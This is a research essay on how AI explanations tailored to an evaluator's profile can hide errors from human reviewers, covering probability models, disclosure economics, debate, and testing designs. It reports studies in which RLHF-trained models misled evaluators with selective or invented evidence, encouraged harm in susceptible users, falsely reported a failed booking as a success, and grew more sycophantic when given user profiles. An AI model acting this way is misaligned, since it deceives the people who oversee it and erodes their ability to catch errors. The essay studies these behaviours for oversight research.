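A simple calculation shows how much the choice of sentences can matter. Suppose a report has ten aspects, such as the sample, the arithmetic and the legal standard, and exactly one contains a flaw, with each equally likely to be the one. A reviewer always checks the same three aspects out of habit, and she also checks three that the explanation raises. For now, suppose she always finds the flaw if she checks the aspect that contains it.

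An untailored explanation raises three randomly chosen aspects. She already checks 30% of these on average, so the explanation adds an average of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 new ones. That brings her total to 5.1 aspects and her chance of catching the flaw to 0.51. Her chance stays at 0.30 if a matching explanation raises the three aspects she already checks, and rises to 0.60 if a gap-filling explanation raises three others.

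The same list of three habits can therefore help or harm her. Matching lowers her chance of catching the flaw by 21 percentage points, while gap-filling raises it by only 9. Gap-filling adds less because her habits are narrow, so even an untailored explanation will usually raise something she would have overlooked. If the system's profile of her is pure guesswork, her chance of catching the flaw is 0.51 with either kind of tailoring, the same as with none.

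Repetition can also make her too confident that a report is sound. Suppose one report in five contains a flaw. If she checks three aspects and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the report is flawed falls from 20% to about 15%. If she checks six, it falls to about 9%. If she reads a matching explanation and counts the same three aspects twice, she will put the chance at about 9% when it is still about 15%.

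In real reports, unlike in this example, some aspects are more likely to contain flaws than others, and experienced reviewers may check three of them because most flaws occur there. If those three contained 60% of all flaws, the chance of finding a flaw would be 0.60 with a matching explanation, 0.72 with an untailored one and 0.77 with a gap-filling one. The order stays the same, but the type of explanation makes less difference.

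Checks also fail. Suppose the reviewer finds a flaw with probability q when she checks one of her usual aspects, and with probability r when she checks an unfamiliar one. A matching explanation then has some value, because it prompts a second look at aspects where she might have missed something the first time. If this second look is independent of the first, her chances are

matching: 0.3 × (2q − q²)

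gap-filling: 0.3 × (q + r)

Gap-filling is better whenever r is greater than q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. So if the lawyer would recognise more than a quarter of the flaws in unfamiliar aspects, she is better off looking there than rechecking what she knows. She would probably recognise that many if the explanation stated plainly who was missing from the figures, but she might not if it gave her a table of missing values. A gap-filling explanation therefore also has to be one she can understand.

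The calculation also assumes that people will properly check an aspect once it is raised. The second study in *Confirmation bias* gives some reason to doubt this. Half of its 106 participants received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list was the same for everyone, so it was an untailored attempt to fill gaps. It did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. When GPT-4 was wrong, the list also did not make participants move towards its answer any less.

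Part of the problem was the quality of the questions. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The researchers also suggest that the lists may have divided people's attention between GPT-4's questions and their own ideas. A gap-filling explanation could have the same effect. If the lawyer has time to check only three aspects, anything new she checks will replace something she would have checked competently.

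### Three reviewers

Companies often ask several people to review the same output, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three reviewers read the report, and each usually checks three of its ten aspects, with no overlap. Together they check nine. A shared, untailored explanation covers the same three random aspects for everyone. Matching explanations cover the three aspects each reviewer already checks. Gap-filling explanations cover, for each reviewer, the three aspects that one of the others usually checks, so two people check each of the nine.

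The result depends on how many objections it takes to stop the report. The table covers two cases. In the first, reviewers always find a flaw when they check the right aspect. In the second, each finds it 70% of the time, independently of the others, and someone who misses a flaw would miss it again on a second look.

| Explanations | One objection, perfect checks | Two objections, perfect checks | One objection, 70% checks | Two objections, 70% checks |
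|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.90 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Shared, untailored | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Gap-filling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

If one objection is enough and checks are perfect, matching does almost no damage because the reviewers habitually check different aspects. The panel misses the flaw only if it is in the tenth aspect, which nobody checks, so the panel catches it with probability 0.90. The shared explanation raises that aspect 30% of the time, which increases the probability to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.93.

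If two people must object, a panel given matched explanations cannot catch the flaw, because only one person checks each aspect. The statistician who finds the missing applicants will always be outvoted. With the shared explanation, two people can catch the flaw only if it is in one of the three aspects that everyone reads about. With gap-filling explanations, at least two people check each of nine aspects.

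A company might still have good reasons to require two objections. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound reports, a panel of three will reject about 27% of them when one objection is enough and about 3% when two are required.

Once checks can fail, gap-filling is also best when one objection is enough, because a second person may see what the first overlooked. This benefit depends on how independent their misses are. Suppose instead that 30% of flaws are too well hidden for any reviewer to find, and that everyone finds the rest. If one objection is required, the gap-filling panel's catch rate falls from 0.82 to 0.63, the same as the matching panel's. If two are required, it rises from 0.44 to 0.63, because reviewers who find the same flaws also support each other's objections.

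A panel that can act on one objection can be more likely to catch a flaw when its reviewers' checks never overlap than when they are independent. Three reviewers who each had an independent 0.30 chance of catching the flaw would together catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. The reviewers with matching explanations also have a 0.30 chance each, but together they reach 0.90 because their checks never overlap.

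Explanations that agree with reviewers' beliefs could undo much of this protection. If each reviewer's explanation reassured her enough that she checked only two of her usual three aspects, the panel with matching explanations would catch 0.60 of errors instead of 0.90. The reviewers would all check the same report less thoroughly, though for different reasons.

There is little direct evidence on whether evaluators are more likely to miss the same errors when their explanations are tailored. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, participants with mainstream views who had a single adviser ended at 56% accuracy and sceptics at 64%, though the difference was not significant in a model that accounted for other characteristics. These averages do not show whether the two groups misjudged the same claims, which a company would need to know when choosing a panel.

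### What a wary reader can infer

An evaluator who knows that the system selects its sentences might allow for that selection. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually by modeling a seller who can't lie but can choose which facts to disclose.

In the simplest version, sellers can prove the quality of their product, graded from A to E, or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, sellers with an A will disclose their grade to avoid being mistaken for average. That lowers the average quality of the silent products, so sellers with a B will want to disclose too. This continues until only sellers with an E have a reason to stay silent, and buyers correctly treat silence as a bad sign. Economists call this unravelling. A lawyer who reasoned this way would notice that her explanation did not mention the sample and suspect that something was wrong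 with the sample.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) sets out when such scepticism is enough. A decision-maker may get all the relevant information from even a single interested party if she thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. The lawyer does not meet these conditions because, although she may know that the system favours its own finding, she does not know that an explanation could have covered the treatment of incomplete files.

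Unravelling also assumes that the seller has room to disclose everything. An explanation doesn't have room for everything, so a topic may be missing only because something else took its place. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani model this case in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (2019). A product has two attributes, worth u₁ and u₂ to the buyer, and she wants it if u₁ + u₂ is greater than R, the value of her best alternative. The seller can reveal only one attribute. A seller who knows nothing about the buyer picks one at random. A seller who has her profile reveals the one she will like better, as when a ski resort advertises family activities to parents and snowboarding to young people.

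The buyer's estimate of the product depends on whether she realises this. Let u_d be the value of the attribute she sees and E[u] be the average value of an attribute.

unaware: u_d + E[u]

aware: u_d + E[u | u ≤ u_d]

The unaware buyer assumes that the hidden attribute is average, while the aware buyer knows that it must be worse than the one she has seen. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both buyers see 0.6, the unaware buyer estimates a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The aware buyer knows that the hidden value is between 0 and 0.6, so she estimates 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If both need a total of at least 1, the unaware buyer accepts the product and the aware buyer declines it.

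Hoffmann and colleagues note that their math also covers a seller who runs two tests of quality and reports the better result, which is closer to an evaluator's situation. Suppose a report has two parts, each with a quality score evenly spread between 0 and 1, and is good enough if the scores total at least 1. Half of all reports are then good enough. The formulas give the following results.

| Part that the evaluator sees | Good reports approved | Bad reports approved (missed errors) | Correct decisions |
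|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| The better part, and she is unaware | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| The better part, and she allows for it | 89% | 22% | 83% |

Selection doubles the unaware evaluator's missed errors, although her overall accuracy stays the same because she also approves more good reports. The aware evaluator approves more good reports and fewer bad ones than if the system had chosen at random, because she can infer something about the worse part from seeing the better one. Hoffmann and colleagues show that awareness brings this benefit for most of the commonly used distributions of values. They also find that a seller will always be tempted to use a profile secretly, because selection makes any buyer who does not suspect it more likely to accept.

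In their theory, competition can protect even unaware buyers. If several similar sellers all select in the same way, buyers overrate each product by a similar amount, so they make the same choice they would have made without the selection. An evaluator who compares two answers with equally selective explanations has some of this protection, but the lawyer does not, because she judges one report against a fixed standard.

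### When wariness fails

People are less wary than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender knew a hidden number and had evidence about it, each piece informative but not conclusive. The sender could show a receiver some of this evidence but couldn't fake any. The receiver tried to guess the number, while the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible. The researchers varied how many pieces the sender could show (one or three) and how many the sender could choose from (10, 50, or only as many as could be shown).

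When senders had more choice, they showed more favourable evidence and receivers became more sceptical of it, evidently because they understood that it had been selected. But receivers did not discount the evidence enough, and they guessed too high in all six versions. Their mistakes were about as large when senders withheld evidence, but selection was far more common, so it distorted their guesses more overall. A minority of senders held back favourable evidence when it would have been misleading.

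Farina and colleagues also point out that requiring senders to show a minimum amount of evidence would achieve little when there is plenty to choose from, because senders would meet the minimum with favourable items. Similarly, a longer explanation for the lawyer could just add more discussion of the law.

Receivers in this experiment knew exactly how many pieces of evidence the sender had. Farina and colleagues designed it this way to isolate the effect of selection, and they acknowledge that people outside the laboratory often don't know this number. The lawyer can't judge how selective the explanation she receives is if she doesn't know whether its content was chosen from ten facts or a thousand.

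Other experiments find similar failures. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that many people were not sceptical enough about information a sender withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. Evaluators often lack such feedback, because a missed error may come to light months later or never. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose up to two attributes. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious about an attribute the senders withheld, particularly if they had disclosed the other, but receivers did not become more suspicious. The lawyer's situation is similar, because full disclosure about the law gives no reassurance about the data.

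All of these theories and experiments assume that the sender knows which facts are unfavourable, but the system that wrote the lawyer's explanation had not detected that its finding was wrong. It wrote about the statute because she is a lawyer, and would have done the same if the sample had been complete. Even a perfectly rational reader therefore could not infer a problem with the sample from the fact that the explanation doesn't mention it.

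An evaluator could respond to tailoring by being more suspicious of every report, but this would change only her criterion, the threshold at which she accepts a report. To tell good reports from bad ones, she has to look at something her explanation left out, and general suspicion does not help her find it.

### Adding an opposing voice

A second adviser who wants the report rejected has a reason to mention the missing applicants, and so might tell her about them. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove her need to know the relevant variables in advance.

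Rahman and colleagues tested this in another 448 sessions with the same 68 people. Two GPT-4o advisers argued opposite sides of a COVID-19 claim over three rounds, and participants could question either of them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas it had fallen from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. People with mainstream views were much more accurate with two advisers than with one (71.1% against 55.9%), but the difference for sceptics was smaller and not statistically significant (69.0% against 64.3%).

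Among people with mainstream views, debate's advantage came from protecting answers that were already right. They abandoned about 13% of their initially right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing from a single adviser. Debate corrected initially wrong answers about 43% of the time, close to the single adviser's average of 42%. That average combines a correction rate of 78% when the adviser disagreed with the person and 9% when it agreed.

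For tailoring, the relevant comparison is the sessions where the adviser agreed with the participant, not the average, because an explanation matched to an evaluator's beliefs would resemble that adviser. The gap between 9% and 43% suggests that an opponent could help a lot in such cases. The sample is small, since only 43 sessions had a wrong adviser agreeing with a mistaken participant who held mainstream views.

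The first study in *Confirmation bias* gives weaker support. People who read the model's arguments for both answers did not improve significantly more than people who did not. In an unplanned analysis, those who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but they were also less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general, and their stated confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy. When a model is right three times out of four, this extra doubt will also lead people to question some correct answers.

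The advisers in both experiments knew nothing about the people they were addressing. Rahman and colleagues did test the effect of such knowledge on simulated readers, with GPT-4o playing people who had the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These readers were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters had the reader's profile and 77.3% when neither did. The results show no sign that tailoring did harm, perhaps because both debaters could tailor their arguments equally. But GPT-4o played both the debaters and the readers, and the experiment did not test giving a profile to only one debater.

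Opposition can also create new mistakes. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, presents a theoretical model of court cases in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. Letting each party try to persuade the court that the other has withheld something relevant makes verdicts worse unless there are appropriate safeguards. A debater could similarly persuade the lawyer that a good report left out something relevant.

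The COVID-19 claims also suited debate better than the aptitude test would. Both advisers had relevant reference material, and the dispute was about how to interpret published evidence. In the lawyer's case, the opponent would need access to the data notes and would need to recognise that the deleted files mattered. A second copy of the system that made the mistake might overlook them too. Even an opponent that found the problem might make a legal objection instead of explaining it, if it knew she was a lawyer.

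## Would a model learn to suit its explanations to its evaluators without being told to?

In the aptitude-test example, the system wrote about the statute because its reader was a lawyer. Her approval of the report had no effect on the system, but people's verdicts do affect a model in training, which could learn from them that different people approve different explanations.

In principle, a model has an incentive to do this, but the evidence is fragmentary. Models can infer things about their users, people sometimes reward agreement, and one model trained on simulated users learned to treat a susceptible minority differently. None of the studies below shows a commercial model learning to tailor explanations to the individuals who rate it. A model may be more likely to learn a general habit of agreeing, which becomes tailoring once it has a profile of the evaluator.

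### How approval can reward tailoring

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A rating reflects what the evaluator believes about an answer, so if the lawyer believes a false finding, she approves it and the model gets the same reward as it would for a true one. If she tends to approve legal explanations and the statistician tends to approve statistical ones, a model that can tell them apart will get more reward by giving each of them the kind they tend to approve. The model can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces any behavior that gets good ratings.

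Suppose each of them approves 80% of explanations written for their own profession and 50% of those written for the other's, and each rates half of the reports. A model that always writes the same kind of explanation earns approval 65% of the time. A model that guesses the reader correctly with probability p, and writes accordingly, earns approval with probability

0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.3p

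This is more than 65% whenever p is above 0.5, so tailoring raises the approval rate if the model guesses better than chance. But if the model can write a general explanation that each reader approves 75% of the time, tailoring raises the rate only if the model guesses correctly more than five times in six.

The incentive therefore requires that the model can identify the evaluator or infer something about her, and that evaluators differ in ways it can predict. It also requires that errors usually go undiscovered. Suppose the lawyer approves a false finding 80% of the time with a matching explanation and 40% of the time with a gap-filling one. An approval earns the model 1 point and a rejection earns nothing. If developers discover an approved error with probability k and then deduct P points, the average rewards are

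matching: 0.8 × (1 − kP)

gap-filling: 0.4 × (1 − kP)

The matching explanation earns more as long as kP is less than 1, where k is the number of points developers deduct when they discover a hidden error and P is the chance that they discover it. If they only take back the original point, hiding the error earns more unless they discover every error. If they discover one in five, they have to deduct more than 5 points for each one to make hiding errors earn less.

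The same reward also encourages a model to explain a true finding in words the lawyer can follow.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Knowing an evaluator's beliefs can also help developers interpret her ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. Taken at face value, those ratings reward holding the hand in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators thought they had seen a grasp could conclude that they value grasping, and reward that instead.

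Lang and Forré turn this idea into a formal model. An evaluator cares about certain features of an AI's behaviour, and R records how much she values each one. For a behaviour ξ, λ(ξ) records how strongly each feature is actually present. After she observes o, ε(o) records how strongly she believes each feature is present. The true value of the behaviour and her rating of it are then

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

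G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. She rates by applying her real values to what she believes happened.

For example, suppose the lawyer values sound law at 3 and a complete sample at 5, and assumes that any report with sound law also has a complete sample.

| Report | True value | What the lawyer believes | Her rating |
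|---|---|---|---|
| Sound law, complete sample | 8 | Both are fine | 8 |
| Sound law, missing applicants | 3 | Both are fine | 8 |
| Unsound law, missing applicants | 0 | Neither is fine | 0 |

A model trained on these ratings gains nothing by putting the missing applicants back. Developers who know what she believes can tell that both ratings of 8 are for a report with sound law and a complete sample. But they can't tell how much the second report is worth. Her ratings would be the same if she valued sound law at 8 and the sample at 0, and then the second report really would be worth 8.

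Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it equals

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here V is the set of values that developers consider possible, and ker(E) contains the changes to her values that would not affect any of her ratings. Λ converts those changes into changes in the true value of each behaviour. The ambiguity disappears if weighted combinations of her beliefs about the things she rates can reproduce the true features of every possible behaviour. In the example, one more rating is enough. If developers tell the lawyer that a report with sound law is missing applicants, she will rate it 3, and they can infer that she values a complete sample at 5.

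In practice, developers won't know exactly what an evaluator believes, or even which features she has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore introduce belief model covering. The developers' model of an evaluator covers the correct model if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, developers can use it in place of the correct model. For example, a model that tracks ten facts about a sample could cover the correct model of a lawyer who thinks only about whether the sample is "fair", if her idea of fairness is a weighted sum of those facts and her beliefs follow the same weights.

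They suggest adapting large pretrained models to provide the features, but the proposal is preliminary and the work is theoretical. A flexible model is more likely to cover an evaluator's real beliefs, but it usually leaves more possibilities open, so developers would need more varied ratings to choose between them.

If the method worked, developers would correct the lawyer's rating of the second report from 8 to 3, which would remove the reward for hiding an error by leaving out applicants. But they would need a different correction for each evaluator. The statistician notices that applicants are missing and rates the same report 3. If developers assumed that he shared the lawyer's beliefs, they would wrongly conclude that he sees little value in a fully sound report.

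### Do people reward agreement?

People seem to prefer an AI that shares their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) asked 1,000 people to discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worthwhile, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent.

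The ratings that developers use for training show a weaker preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for signs that three sets of human ratings reward sycophancy. Many researchers use this word for any tendency to agree with or flatter the user, but this paper uses it only for agreement when the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. The researchers compared how agreeable the preferred and alternative answers were.

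| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

These results may differ from those of Eder and colleagues partly because participants in that study met an assistant that clearly agreed or clearly disagreed with them, whereas in these datasets both answers often agreed with the user to the same degree. A preference for agreement can't affect a rating if the two answers agree equally.

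Some of the preference is also reasonable, because people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The strength of the incentive therefore seems to depend on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge.

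Written grading criteria can also give a model an incentive to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write criteria for rewarding values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention agreement, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small Llama model, using a language model as the grader. Models trained with criteria that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The gap grew during training, from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. But the researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Among another 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate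 agreement and others reduced it.

Evaluators may reward a model less for personalisation than for agreement. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a questionnaire about the participant for another, and no personal information for the third. Participants noticed the personalisation, but they did not find the personalised models more competent, useful or appropriate, and did not feel closer to them. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose over the five days in every group.

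On the last day, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The group whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations). This could mean their judgement improved, but the comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The estimate for impossible suggestions is also too imprecise to rule out an increase of the same size, so these participants may have become more willing to accept suggestions in general.

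The researchers personalised the models in this study through the prompt, not by training them on ratings, and instructed them to use what participants had told them without speculating further. The results suggest that people don't automatically reward a model for using information about them, but don't show whether people would reward a model that used it to work out what they wanted to hear.

### What models have learned from feedback

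In older experiments, training on feedback made models better at getting evaluators to approve wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

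These models did not adapt to individuals. For question answering, the reward came from a model trained on many people's ratings, so training favoured whatever evaluators in general tended to miss.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed a model learning to treat people differently. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, background text implied that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage such behaviour in them while responding appropriately to the others. In a separate simulation, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users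 couldn't see the error message. Trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy.

This experiment was designed to meet all the conditions for the incentive. The background text identified the susceptible users, they reliably approved different answers from everyone else, and nobody corrected the ratings later. Real evaluators are less predictable than simulated ones. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can exploit differences in what evaluators approve, but not how common such differences are among professional raters.

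### What a profile or memory adds

More recent experiments have mostly tested finished models, so they don't show how the models came to behave as they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages in which invented users made claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. All 14 models now have successors, which may behave differently.

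A profile of a different user made little difference. As with Munduku's borrowed profiles, this shows that the effect depended on a match, in this case between the profile and the message. But the researchers had designed each message to lead a model to agree with that particular user, so the profile was probably more relevant to the claim than it would be in most real conversations. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. When that conversation was about maths and science, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no personal information.

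Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used information from 38 US students who spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it contained no suggestion that the person had done something wrong.

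| Model | Sycophantic answers without personal information | Change with a memory profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |

These increases are much larger than most of those Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, but the profiles may not be the only cause, because the prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. When the models had the full conversations instead, sycophancy rose by only 12 points for Gemini and 2 for Claude. Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy rose more with the conversations than with the profile, by 25 points, but it also rose by 15 points after unrelated conversations that contained no information about the user.

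A second test in the same study comes closer to showing whether models tailor explanations without being told to. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a possible US government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. In some cases the models were given the student's conversations, but the request did not mention the student's views. Students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. The models also guessed the students' political views, and 71% of students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude's.

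The explanations were about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to students' views, on a four-point scale, when the model could guess those views accurately. Having the conversations did not, on its own, make them closer. This is what one would expect if the models used what they had inferred. But the researchers could not randomly assign whose views were easy to guess, and students who had discussed politics with the chatbot may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings.

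Stored memories can also lead a model to repeat an evaluator's mistakes. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs open-ended questions with memories of a user's false beliefs or claimed expertise, and describes models deferring to the supposed expert's earlier opinions even when they were clearly wrong. If the statistician once said that incomplete files rarely matter, a system that remembers his profession and that remark might use the remark to justify dropping the 400 applicants. He would then read his own opinion as if it were independent support. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a related failure, in which a model confirms a memory it doesn't have. If the lawyer wrongly recalled that the system had already checked the sample, the system might agree.

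### Pooled and anonymous ratings

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training teaches models to suit individual raters. Developers often train a single reward model on many people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. If the statistician and the lawyer rated the same explanations anonymously, the reward model would give the legal and statistical versions equal scores, whoever the reader was, because each wins approval 65% of the time. The general explanation, with 75% approval, would score higher than either.

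The gain from tailoring may be small even when a reward model has a profile of each person. Personalisation of this kind never added more than one percentage point in the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Pooling evaluators' ratings does not protect them from errors that most of them miss. Wen and colleagues trained models on pooled ratings, and people still approved more of the models' wrong answers after training. This training rewards a model more for exploiting blind spots that many evaluators share than for exploiting those of only a few.

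Removing names from ratings may not make them anonymous. People who vote in Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so a voter who quotes a statute reveals something about their background. A reward model could learn that people who write like lawyers prefer legal explanations. Raters who judge answers to other people's questions reveal much less. The incentive to tailor explanations is probably strongest when a model learns from its own users' approval and also remembers them, because the person rating the explanation is then the person whose profile the model has.

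A model might also tailor its explanations without having learned anything about individuals. Training on pooled ratings can teach it to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, since this pleases people with very different opinions. The habit makes little difference when the model has no information about its reader. If a company later gives it a profile of the lawyer, the habit will produce explanations that fit her beliefs, even if she never rated an answer during training.

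Some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results fit this account. Human raters preferred agreeable answers more strongly when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without being given any profile, the 14 finished models also agreed inappropriately more often with such users (34.2% of messages) than with the most open ones (14.0%). The researchers did not train models on these ratings, so they can't say whether one pattern caused the other.

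## How can tailoring be tested and limited so that evaluators still catch errors?

A company can test how tailored explanations affect its evaluators, regardless of why the model wrote them. It would give the evaluators reports with known errors, vary the explanations, and count how many errors the evaluators approve. Researchers do not yet seem to have run this experiment with explanations tailored to individuals.

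There is even less evidence on how to limit tailoring. The safeguard with the most support is giving every evaluator the same evidence in a form that is easy to open, but that support comes from a study of untailored explanations. Most other safeguards are sensible, but nobody has tested them on evaluators. They all have drawbacks, usually that they take up the evaluator's time.

### An experiment with planted errors

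The experiment needs three kinds of explanation: one that isn't tailored, one tailored to the evaluator's own profile, and one tailored to another evaluator's profile, as in Munduku's study of sentence order. For each kind, some of the outputs being explained are correct, and the rest contain an error that the researchers know about.

If people approve more wrong outputs when explanations are tailored to their own profile than when they aren't tailored at all, tailoring does harm. Giving them explanations tailored to a borrowed profile helps to explain why. If these do just as much harm, the cause is probably something tailored explanations share, such as being longer or more fluent. If they do less, the fit between explanation and reader matters. The lawyer should borrow the statistician's profile, since another lawyer's might be almost the same as hers.

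Evaluators should approve or reject each report before answering questions about it, because a question about the sample could alert the lawyer to the missing applicants. Researchers can use the answers to measure comprehension, and the approvals and rejections to calculate each evaluator's sensitivity (how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones) and criterion (how readily they approve).

The planted errors should be of at least two kinds. A matching explanation might lead the lawyer to miss 60% of data errors instead of 40%, but only 20% of legal errors instead of 40%. With equal numbers of each, her overall miss rate would stay at 40% and hide the harm. The errors should also be ones the system could make without detecting them. If researchers told it to defend a finding it had identified as false, they would be testing deception instead.

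### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose evaluators miss 40% of errors with untailored explanations, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 50%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of wrong outputs that people must judge in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.50. This comes to about 385. Detecting a rise to only 45% would take about 1,530.

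If 5% of a system's outputs are naturally wrong, people would have to judge about 7,700 outputs in each condition to encounter 385 errors. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, and if they make 20% of the outputs wrong, 1,925 judgements are enough. But people who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work, so the experiment may underestimate how many errors they normally miss.

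The figure of 385 also assumes that the judgements are independent, but they are not if one lawyer makes them all. If each person judges ten wrong outputs, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 730. Giving everyone all three kinds of explanation, on different reports, reduces this problem because each person's leniency then affects all three conditions.

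Finding out why people miss more errors takes more data than detecting the increase. If missed errors rise from 40% to 50% while people still approve 80% of right outputs, their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (d′) falls from 1.10 to 0.84. Detecting that fall takes about 890 right and 890 wrong outputs per condition. If the same rise came entirely from a greater readiness to approve (a change in criterion), about 235 of each would be enough to detect it. A study with 385 of each could therefore show that tailoring increases missed errors without showing whether a stricter standard for approval would fix the problem.

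### What is an explanation worth?

A company also has to weigh missed errors against needless rejections. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They first assign a payoff to each combination of decision and outcome. In one of their examples, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy is worth 0.5. They then define three values:

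theoretic value = R_X − R_∅

human-complementary value = R_X − R_A

behavioural value = B − B_¬E

R_X is the average payoff for an ideal decision-maker who fully uses the information about each case. R_∅ is the payoff for an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each outcome is, and R_A is the payoff for one who sees only what a person decided without the explanation. B is the payoff that real people achieve with the explanation, and B_¬E is the payoff they achieve without it.

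Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the case and the AI's prediction has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. The lawyer's explanation can help her only because she does not fully use the data notes. The theoretic value is therefore the largest possible gain from using the information better, and it is the same for every explanation.

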